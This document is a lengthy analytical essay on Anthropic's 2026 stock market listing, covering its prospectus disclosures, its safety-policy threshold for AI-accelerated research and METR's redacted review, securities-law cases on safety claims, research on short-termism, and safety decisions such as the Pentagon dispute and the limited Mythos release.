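Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. As he reads it, the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and presents most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. Nolan seems to reach the opposite judgment, but she is comparing the filing with what other companies tell investors, while Mowshowitz is comparing it with what people at Anthropic have said elsewhere. Readers who know that Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent would expect more than a brief mention of that risk.

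Anthropic could probably omit such an estimate lawfully. The estimate concerns AI in general rather than Anthropic's products and is already public, so it adds little to the total mix of information. Long disclosures aren't necessarily candid either. Courts tend to excuse a wrong forecast if specific warnings came with it, so lawyers have a reason to add warnings but not to rank them.

According to Mowshowitz, the filing also makes recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, the core of Anthropic's business strategy, and states that the company will lose to its rivals without it. On this reading, the strategy depends on Anthropic's models doing more of its research, even though the risk factors warn investors about models that do such work.

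### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), provides for published risk reports, with rules on redactions and external review. One of its thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI development. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes this threshold as a doubling of the pace. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects such a speed-up.

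On 2 November, a week after its S-1 became public, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that this language was new and that meeting the threshold would trigger extra safety rules. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in another amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic filed its third amendment, *S-1/A-3*, on 17 November, the day before it priced the shares.

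Facebook's case shows why the change from "may" to "had" matters. In its 2016 annual report, Facebook warned that other companies could misuse its users' data, although it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The company paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 to settle charges that it had presented a known event as hypothetical. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let shareholders sue over the same warnings. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without a decision. If Anthropic had concluded that it met the threshold and still sold shares on 18 November with "may" in its prospectus, it would have risked a similar suit.

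Securities law therefore gave Anthropic a strong reason to publish an awkward fact about its safety policy just before the largest share sale on record. A company whose research is speeding up this much may be more dangerous, but it may also be worth more, and the disclosure doesn't seem to have put buyers off.

### What METR saw and investors did not

Between the two November amendments, the outside evaluator METR published its own view of the same question. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave it internal training data, interviews with researchers and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

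Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) repeated the figure but left out that it applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clearly stated problem and an answer that can be graded. It is less clear how far the gains extend to open-ended research.

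The estimate is also rough. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR's main analysis used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and found that scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI but called this estimate subjective.

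Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of the seven founders and the officer responsible for the safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. METR did not endorse that reasoning and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

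The explanation is plausible for reasons of both mission and profit, and outsiders can't tell which motive is behind it. A method that doubles the pace of research would be very valuable to a competitor, and publishing it might also speed up the race that worries people at Anthropic. Securities law generally doesn't require a company to reveal trade secrets or publish all the data behind a conclusion it has disclosed. Telling investors that it had met its threshold was probably enough for Anthropic to comply.

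The redacted public version of Anthropic's August risk report left out a caveat from the private version. Brinsa writes that the public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was also just below two, but it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told the public more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

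A listed company would need to be more careful with a statement like "Not yet by a factor of 2" in the public version. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration document can still mislead if the document omits facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. The Court gave the example of a company that calls its conduct lawful while knowing that the federal government disagrees. Anthropic's statement was an estimate, and the doubts about it appeared only in the private version. A suit over the August report would face serious obstacles because the report was not a registration document, Anthropic had no public shareholders then, and METR's account was available before the IPO, but the last two obstacles won't apply to Anthropic's next risk report.

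No securities rule requires Anthropic to give METR access or publish METR's findings, so the terms depend on their agreement. Anthropic could veto publication of an earlier review of another part of the August report, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers' conclusions did not change. METR (2026) also published criticism in May, judging that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Such outside reviews gave the public more detail about the acceleration than the quoted sentences in the S-1 amendments did, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for information and redact the results.

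### When a safety promise becomes a securities claim

Investors have sued over safety claims in older industries, usually after an accident. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners. Massey had told investors that safety was its priority and had published an injury rate that compared well with the industry's. Shareholders alleged that the figures were false and the safety program largely a pretense. A federal judge in West Virginia allowed the case to proceed in 2012, and it settled for $265 million.

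Boeing paid $200 million to the SEC in 2022 over its statements about the 737 MAX. After the first of two fatal crashes, it had assured the public that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown. According to the SEC, Boeing already knew from an internal review that the plane's flight control software posed an ongoing safety problem. Boeing settled without admitting or denying the findings.

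Many such claims fail because courts dismiss the statement as puffery, meaning praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit treated Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics, which its chief executive had broken, as puffery because such codes are "inherently aspirational". In 2019 the appeals court in New York threw out a suit over the health insurer Cigna's general statements about its commitment to following the rules, calling one of them a "textbook example" of puffery.

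Boeing's claim was hardly more precise than Cigna's, and the SEC's case against Boeing never reached a court, which might have dismissed the claim as puffery. But Boeing made its claim about one aircraft, in response to a crash, while holding specific information to the contrary. An AI company therefore takes almost no legal risk by saying "We take safety seriously" in ordinary times. It takes a greater risk if it calls a particular model safe the week after its own testers have found a serious problem.

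Promises about future conduct are harder to challenge than statements about current practice. The statement "We delay any model that fails this test" is false if the company has just released a model that failed. The promise "We will delay any model that fails" is fraudulent only if the company did not mean it at the time. The company may later change its mind, provided it stops repeating the old promise. Anthropic once committed to pausing development if it could not be sure its models were safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company has since replaced that commitment with more flexible responses. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the new version as the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic announced the change openly and had no public shareholders at the time, so a securities claim over the old pledge would be weak.

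Shareholders may struggle to win damages even for a specific false statement. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, BP told investors about improvements to its safety systems. Shareholders argued that these statements hid the true risk of a disaster, and wanted compensation for the whole fall in the share price after the spill. In 2015 a federal appeals court refused to let those who bought before the explosion sue as a single class on that theory, because some of them might have bought the shares even knowing the risk was higher. Anthropic could make this argument more easily than BP, because its shareholders bought despite a prospectus that mentioned existential risk.

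Given these cases, a company's lawyers could sensibly advise it to keep its promises, or at least to stop advertising those it has dropped. They could also sensibly advise it to make vaguer promises, because both the public and a plaintiff can check a commitment to run a named test and publish the result. After a listing, a safety team that wants to publish a precise commitment may have to persuade the company's securities lawyers first.

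Law and customer demands limit how vague an AI company can become. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and bans materially false or misleading statements about it. Business customers also want details before they trust a model with their data. Anthropic became more specific in its November amendments, naming a threshold in its own safety policy and disclosing that the company had met it. But those amendments described something that had already happened, and a company is more tempted to be vague when it decides what to promise next.

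### What OpenAI will have to disclose

The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has written to the SEC, asking it to ensure that OpenAI discloses each of its governance risks, and what each could cost investors, before the company lists. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to the coalition, argue that the SEC should pause the IPO or attach conditions to it until OpenAI has done so. They point out that no charity of this type has taken a company it controls public. One risk they list is the Foundation's ability to keep control after selling its shares.

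The SEC can delay a registration while it waits for better disclosure, but it cannot reject a company because its governance is bad for the public. The coalition therefore has to present its case as a matter of investor protection. As a result, although it wants the Foundation to be a strong and independent charity, it asks OpenAI in its letter to warn investors about the Foundation's power. Anthropic's prospectus likewise discusses the Trust under "Risks Related to our Governance Structure".

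Aguilar and Bracy also object to the SEC's proposal to require less disclosure for higher-valued IPOs, part of an effort to "Make IPOs Great Again". The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that heavy disclosure rules discourage companies from going public and give investors too much immaterial detail. The length of Anthropic's risk factors gives his argument some support. But a company with a structure as unusual as OpenAI's is poorly suited to a shorter prospectus, because investors cannot rely on what they know about ordinary companies.

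Lighter rules would affect omissions more than lies. If the SEC no longer required OpenAI to disclose a particular fact, the company could often leave it out without legal risk, unless its absence made something else in the prospectus misleading. Lying would still be illegal, because section 11 and the ban on securities fraud are in statutes that the SEC cannot repeal.

Under the rules in force at the start of 2026, OpenAI's prospectus would have to describe transactions of more than $120,000 in which a director has a material interest, which might well include its contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. OpenAI would also have to attach its charter and its material contracts, which may include the unpublished contract on the Safety and Security Committee's powers. It could redact terms that are both immaterial and confidential, but it would be hard to call the committee's power to stop a release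 immaterial.

Critics may not have long to study the document. A company that submits a confidential draft normally has to make its filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic's S-1 was public for 23 days before pricing. SEC staff release their questions and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which means mid-December at the earliest for Anthropic. The public will probably learn what the SEC asked OpenAI about the Foundation only after OpenAI's shares have begun trading.

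## Quarterly results, share prices and the pressure on safety spending

Shareholders who dislike what they read in Anthropic's filings can sell their shares. A lower share price would not change who sits on the board, but it would make it more expensive for the company to raise money, reduce the value of its employees' pay and cost its executives large sums on paper. Investors can therefore put pressure on the company even though they lack the votes to control it. However, much of the pressure on Anthropic comes from contracts it signed before it had any public shareholders.

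| Source of pressure | Before the listing | What the listing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of new capital | Private investors agreed on a price at each funding round | A new price every trading day, and many more possible buyers |
| Lenders and suppliers | Most of today's contracts already existed | Some conditional funding became cash, and suppliers own more shares |
| Employees' stock pay | Staff held shares but had few chances to sell | Staff see the price daily and can sell after a waiting period |
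| Analysts' forecasts | Outsiders had only occasional leaked figures | Regular forecasts, and results to compare with them |
| Executives' own wealth | Large stakes on paper | The same stakes, with a daily price and a market to sell in |

### The price of new money

When its share price is higher, a company can raise the same amount by selling a smaller stake. Anthropic raised $91.6 billion by selling 1.1 billion shares at $83. At $60, it would have needed to sell more than 1.5 billion shares to raise as much. Demand helped a great deal. A day before pricing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still proposed offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78.

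Selling stock at a low price would reduce the wealth of Anthropic's founders but not their voting power, so they can risk annoying investors more than most founders can, unless the company urgently needs cash.

With its current finances, Anthropic could hold back a model for three months in 2027, lose $5 billion in sales and still pay its bills. Citing the final prospectus, Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale after fees, and that about $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the twelve months after 30 September. The new money alone would cover those commitments and leave about $46 billion. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion available on 30 September, including short-term investments and an unused credit line, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic’s financials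 are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) notes that at the end of June, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks with larger cash reserves.

The later bills are much larger. Anthropic's commitments total $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. It expects to pay $451.6 billion of this before the end of 2030 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). If it pays $70.7 billion in the first twelve months, about $381 billion remains for the 39 months from October 2027 to December 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year.

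Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to spend with it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic acknowledges in the S-1 that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

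Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that a company that orders too little computing power loses customers to competitors, while one that orders too much may be unable to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a pessimistic case, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it could still meet its obligations. If that is still true, a single delayed model should not threaten the company. A series of delays that led large customers to leave might, even if every shareholder approved of the caution behind them.

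OpenAI needs outside money sooner than Anthropic does. Its third-quarter operating loss of $13.5 billion was about 24 times Anthropic's. At that rate, the $20 billion it is trying to raise privately would cover four to five months of losses, though it also raised $122 billion in March. A few large private investors probably have more bargaining power over OpenAI today than Anthropic's public shareholders have over Anthropic.

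### Suppliers that also lend and own shares

Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, "regardless of actual usage", according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which takes the figures from the final prospectus. Both companies also sell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

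These pressures predate the IPO. By June, Amazon held a stake in Anthropic worth about $74 billion at an out-of-date valuation and had agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic had promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services (Fortune (2026)).

It's hard to say which way such a company would push on safety. Google gains as a shareholder when Claude sells well, but as the maker of Gemini it may gain when a Claude model comes out late. As a cloud supplier, it receives its minimum payment either way. Anthropic's main warning to investors about cloud companies is that they may put their own computing needs first or learn from Anthropic's operations how to compete with it. A shortage of computing power would also matter for safety, because Anthropic's safety researchers would be competing with paying customers for what was left.

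Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's promissory notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and each quarter's interest is added to the debt, as Rijo explains. Anthropic can therefore put off its rent, but over five years each $1 billion unpaid would grow to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate or $1.90 billion at the higher one.

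The revenue targets that Google can attach to its funding are more directly relevant to model releases. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public version of the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether delaying one model would make the company miss them.

The listing weakened this particular pressure. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of stock in the private sale (Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026)). Google's purchase counted towards the funding it had already promised, reducing the conditional amount still available from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD had agreed to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and paid half of that at the closing. Together, these changes turned $12.5 billion of conditional money into cash that Anthropic's suppliers can no longer withhold.

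### Pay, forecasts and personal fortunes

Paying staff partly in shares cost Anthropic roughly $1 billion in the third quarter, judging by the gap between its operating loss and the adjusted profit that Nolan reports. If an employee's shares were worth $1 million at the close on 19 November, they were worth about $915,000 a day later. If the price stayed low for a year, Anthropic would have to give its staff more shares or cash, or risk losing some of them to competitors.

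Employees had the same interest in the company's value while it was private, but they didn't see a new share price every trading day. They also want different things, since a salesperson may resent a delayed launch and a safety researcher may resign if the company doesn't delay it.

Analysts at banks and investment firms forecast a listed company's revenue and profit, and its shares often fall when results are lower than forecast. Banks that sell an IPO usually wait 25 days before their analysts publish, so most large banks will start covering Anthropic in mid-December. Anthropic faced a version of this pressure before then. When the press reported its third-quarter revenue in October, prediction market prices implied a fall of about 4 percent in the company's value, according to Mowshowitz.

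The third quarter also shows how mission spending appears in company accounts. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. In an explanation quoted by Rijo, the company attributed the change to $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity. Without the charity program, Anthropic would have reported a profit of about $1.4 billion. Analysts can exclude the charity charge because Anthropic lists it separately, but they can't adjust for a launch that never happened, since it appears only as slower growth.

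Safety testing is cheap by comparison. Spending another $100 million on it in the third quarter would have lowered Anthropic's adjusted operating margin from 15 percent to about 14.4 percent. Few investors would notice, so forecasts probably put more pressure on release dates than on the testing budget.

Executives' own wealth creates similar pressure. A 10 percent fall from the offering price costs each founder about $2 billion on paper, or $400 million once they have given away the 80 percent they pledged. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), found that American companies increased research spending more slowly in years when more of the chief executive's stock was about to become available for sale. In their data, when executives could sell mattered more than how much they owned. Founders who sell on a schedule have more to gain from one good quarter than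 those who hold their shares for decades.

### Studies of short-termism

Economists have long disagreed about whether stock markets make companies sacrifice long-term value for the next set of results. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal's *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), which surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed more than 20 others. About 80 percent said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. About 55 percent would delay a new project for the same reason, even if the delay slightly reduced the company's value.

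Most of these executives worked for companies with steady profits, whereas investors judge Anthropic mainly on growth. They also said what they would do, which is weaker evidence than records of what they did. But their reasons are relevant to a founder-controlled company. The most common reason, which 86 percent gave, was to build credibility with the capital market, and far fewer mentioned bonuses. Anthropic's founders can't lose a shareholder vote, but they may want credibility with investors as much as anyone, since they will probably need to sell more shares.

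Two studies look at physical safety. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found that injury rates were 5 to 15 percent higher at companies that had just met or narrowly beaten analysts' earnings forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. The first group also tended to work their employees harder and to cut discretionary costs. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found that injury rates fell by more than a tenth after private equity firms took listed American companies private, but found no such fall when the company they bought was already private.

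These findings are the closest to the worry about AI developers because they measure harm to people, not only lost investment. Neither study was an experiment, and new owners change many things at once, so other changes could explain the results. Injuries are also frequent enough for a manager to see the effect of a cut in safety spending within months. But an AI developer that shortens its tests for dangerous model behavior might go years without an accident and conclude that the tests were unnecessary.

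*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed and private American firms of similar size in the same industries. The private firms invested about 6.8 percent of their assets each year, against 3.7 percent for the listed ones, and responded more strongly to new opportunities. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news. But *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (Feldman and colleagues, 2021), which used tax returns, found that listed firms invested more once research spending was included.

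This debate is less relevant to Anthropic than its prominence suggests. Most of the private firms in Asker and colleagues' data were small, with a few owners who had no plans to sell, while Anthropic had outside investors waiting for an IPO. A company with $900 billion of commitments is also clearly not investing too little overall. The danger at an AI developer is that it spends enormous sums on making models more capable and neglects research that doesn't bring in customers.

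Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) is more useful here because it tracks what researchers did. He compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one but withdrew. Weak companies might be more likely to withdraw, so he used Nasdaq movements in the two months after filing, which affect whether an IPO goes ahead but have little to do with the quality of a company's research. After going public, companies produced as many patents as before, but other inventors cited the new patents about 40 percent less. Some of the best inventors left, those who stayed did less original work, and the companies bought more technology from outside.

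The same could happen to safety research. A researcher who can easily sell several million dollars of shares can leave to start a company or work for a nonprofit, and those who stay may choose projects whose value is easier to explain. Bernstein found a smaller decline at companies where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had a safer job. Shareholders cannot dismiss Amodei, though the directors chosen by the Trust could.

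Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the problem of stock market short-termism is exaggerated. In *Missing the Target* (2022), he argues that if stock markets punished long-term thinking, American research spending should have fallen as markets grew more powerful, but it rose. Investors also paid high prices for Amazon and Tesla shares long before either company made much money. Anthropic's IPO supports his view, since buyers valued the company at $1.5 trillion despite its operating loss.

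Roe also argues that when one company drops a good project to please the market, another can usually pick it up, so the economy loses little. That holds for a new drug or a better battery but not for safety tests, because a competitor's careful testing of its own model doesn't make a rushed Claude safer. His evidence should reassure anyone worried about how much AI developers invest, but it doesn't show whether they will test their models well.

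Researchers have more recently studied whether founders' control helps. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, in *The Life-Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (2024), found that companies with unequal votes are worth more than similar companies at their IPO, but that the advantage disappears after roughly six to nine years. Kim and Michaely's *Sticking Around Too Long?* (2019) reports that older companies with unequal votes also fall behind on profit margins, innovation and productivity. On this evidence, Anthropic's structure should cost its investors little until the early 2030s. But neither study measures how carefully founders treat the public, and founders whom investors can't replace can either delay a model or rush it.

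### Etsy and Danone

Etsy, which let its B Corp certification lapse in 2017, went public in 2015 with one vote per share and a public commitment to social and environmental goals. Shareholders could elect only about a third of its directors each year, which slows a takeover of the board. By early 2017, Etsy's growth had slowed and its costs were high. Black-and-White Capital, a hedge fund that owned about 2 percent of the shares, demanded lower spending and asked the board to consider selling the company. On 2 May, the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with one of its own members, Josh Silverman. Two larger investors, TPG and Dragoneer, then disclosed that they had together bought about 8 percent of the shares.

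Etsy cut more than a fifth of its staff that year and closed the team that ran its social and environmental work. By the spring of 2019 the share price had more than quadrupled. Silverman's supporters could fairly say that a badly run company does little for its mission, and in 2019 Etsy started paying to offset the carbon emissions from its sellers' shipping. But investors who together held about a tenth of the shares had helped bring about these changes without winning a vote.

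Danone, the French maker of yogurt and bottled water, had a stronger legal commitment. In June 2020 its shareholders voted, with more than 99 percent of votes cast in favor, to make it an *entreprise à mission*, a French legal status for companies with a social purpose in their articles. Its chairman and chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, was a well-known advocate of such companies. Danone's shares fell by more than a quarter that year, while those of Nestlé and Unilever held up much better.

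Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, called for new leadership at Danone. Artisan owned around 3 percent of the company and Bluebell far less. On 1 March 2021 the board tried a compromise that let Faber stay as chairman, and two weeks later it removed him altogether. Danone kept its status as a mission-led company. Faber's removal shows that shareholders can support a mission almost unanimously one year and help to remove its main champion the next. It doesn't prove that investors rejected the mission, because his critics had complained mostly about Danone's weak sales and his management.

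Danone's voting rules gave it some protection. Shares registered to the same holder for two years carried double votes, and no single shareholder could cast more than a set percentage of the votes at a meeting. But investors elected every director at both Danone and Etsy, and the activists' letters worked because the directors thought they might lose the next election.

At Anthropic, an investor who wrote such a letter could not threaten to vote the directors out and could only try to persuade them. Persuasion might work if the business were doing badly. The Trust's directors would probably take a complaint about wasted computing power seriously, but they could reject a demand for faster releases without risking their seats.

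### Quarterly or half-yearly reports

The SEC has required listed companies to report every quarter since 1970. In September 2025, President Trump called for half-yearly reports instead, and in May 2026 the SEC proposed to let each company choose either schedule. Under the present rule, Anthropic's first quarterly report as a listed company will cover January to March 2027.

Research on how reporting frequency affects investment gives mixed results. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) found that American companies invested noticeably less after they moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. Britain required quarterly statements only from 2007 to 2014, and *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal, 2017) found no clear effect on investment. Fewer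 than one company in ten stopped publishing quarterly figures in the first year or so after the requirement ended.

British companies had reason to continue reporting quarterly because investors and analysts wanted the figures. Anthropic might face the same demand. Its revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, and shareholders in a business that changes so fast would dislike waiting six months for results.

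Half-yearly reports would also have a drawback for safety. Listed companies must update their risk factors in each quarterly report if something material has changed. With fewer reports, Anthropic would have fewer fixed dates for telling the public that a danger had grown.

Anthropic could reduce the pressure more simply, without a change in the law, by not issuing earnings forecasts. The SEC requires companies to report past results, but not to predict the next quarter's. Google's founders told investors before its 2004 IPO that they would not give earnings forecasts. Analysts would still make their own, but Anthropic's managers would not have a public target of their own to defend if a test produced a worrying result in the last week of a quarter.

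### Whether public money eases the pressure

Some evidence suggests that a listing gives a developer more freedom. Before its IPO, Anthropic had to go back every few months to a small number of large investors and suppliers, any of which could attach conditions or refuse. Public shareholders have already paid and can't ask the company for their money back.

Acharya and Xu found some support for this in *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (2017). In industries that depend heavily on outside capital, listed companies produced more and better patents than similar private ones. In industries that could pay for research out of their own profits, listed companies had no clear advantage. AI development depends on outside capital as heavily as any industry does. Their result seems to conflict with Bernstein's, but the two studies compared different companies, and a listing could give a company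 more money for research while also making its best researchers more likely to leave.

Public shareholders may also be patient. Index funds hold a company's shares as long as it stays in the index, whatever its quarterly results. Other buyers knew from the prospectus that Anthropic had already turned down some profitable products. A company that explains its reasons and keeps to them can attract investors who agree. Amazon did this for years after Jeff Bezos told shareholders in 1997 that it would put long-term growth ahead of short-term profit. But those shareholders were waiting for larger profits later, and some of the precautions an AI developer might take will never pay off for its investors.

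The relief also depends on how Anthropic uses the money, which it plans to spend on general corporate purposes, including computing. All $117 billion would pay for about one year of its average commitments between late 2027 and 2030. Unless revenue rises far above today's level, Anthropic will have to borrow or sell more shares within a few years. Buyers of any new shares will then have seen several years of its safety decisions and can factor them into the price they offer.

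## Safety decisions that cost money, and who made them

Investors in Anthropic's next offering can look at several decisions from 2026 to see how the company behaves when caution is expensive. It made all of them before its shares began trading. OpenAI's postponed listing may be another example. Management announced most of these decisions, and outsiders know little about what Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's Foundation did.

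### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 the US military was using Claude on its classified networks under a 2025 contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. On 26 February Dario Amodei publicly refused to drop either exception, arguing that existing models were too unreliable to control such weapons. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

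President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The rulings seem to conflict because the case went to two courts. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a federal court in California provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that they "constituted unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment", and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the penalty took effect. The government had also issued a separate designation under a law on the security of federal purchasing, and Anthropic was challenging that one in the appeals court in Washington. This is apparently the designation that a divided panel upheld in September and that Anthropic is still contesting.

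The direct cost was small. Even the full $200 million would have been little more than 1 percent of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Rijo gives for the first half of 2026. The designation could cost more, because military contractors may avoid a supplier the Pentagon has blacklisted. But Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in mid-February to over $30 billion in early April, so growth more than offset any loss. Anthropic could afford this refusal, so the refusal is weak evidence of what the company would do if a third of its sales were at risk.

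Shortly after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the classified networks and said it included similar limits. There is no public record that the Foundation took part in that decision, or that the Trust took part in Anthropic's. The Trust's directors were not yet a majority of Anthropic's board in February.

thesythesis.ai, in *The Filing*, claims that the Pentagon "captured the mission before Wall Street had a chance". That seems wrong for this episode, since Anthropic kept both exceptions. But a government can put pressure on a company in ways that no shareholder can, and Anthropic experienced this again in June.

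### The limited release of Mythos

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company offered the model only to selected organizations, mainly so that they could repair important software before attackers had comparable tools. The trustees took part in this decision, which makes it the clearest public example of the Trust's involvement in a release.

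As far as is publicly known, the role of Anthropic's trustees in these decisions was advisory. Kahn describes them as advising the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and its effects on society. Outsiders don't know what the trustees recommended, or whether management had already reached the same view.

The cost of limiting Mythos's release is hard to estimate because Anthropic was short of computing power in 2026 and might not have been able to serve a large new model to all its customers anyway. Its own staff could still use Mythos, and the publicity probably helped sales of its other models. The limited release therefore cost less than a full ban would have, though a less careful company would have sold Mythos to as many customers as its computers could handle.

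The US government restricted the next version much more severely. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, according to AllMind, it received an export-control directive to cut off access for every foreign national, and it disabled both models for all customers until the controls ended on 30 June. Only a group of US organizations then regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's revenue from all its products averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter, or about $2.3 billion over 18 days. The loss must have been well below that, because the directive covered only two models. Anthropic publicly disputed the reasons for the directive, but neither its trustees nor its shareholders had any say in it.

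Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists the launch of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, newer versions of both models, on 9 November, and the start of the company's presentations to IPO investors on 10 November. Also on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. There is no evidence that it shortened any tests to fit this timetable. But if a late test had gone badly, Anthropic would have had to explain a delayed launch to the investors it was about to ask for roughly $90 billion.

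### OpenAI's reasons for postponing its listing

Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in September, telling Fortune that it would be unwise "given everything happening with safety" and that OpenAI had "a lot of stuff to do" on safety and alignment. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) connects the remark to Jacob Coxon's resignation a few days earlier. Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, left Anthropic warning that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and calls to slow the AI race followed.

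OpenAI had already been planning for months to list in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, counts at least three explanations for the date: the valuation, the company's readiness and now safety. In June, Altman had reportedly turned down an earlier listing at a lower price and was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Stan adds, fairly, that the safety explanation may still be true.

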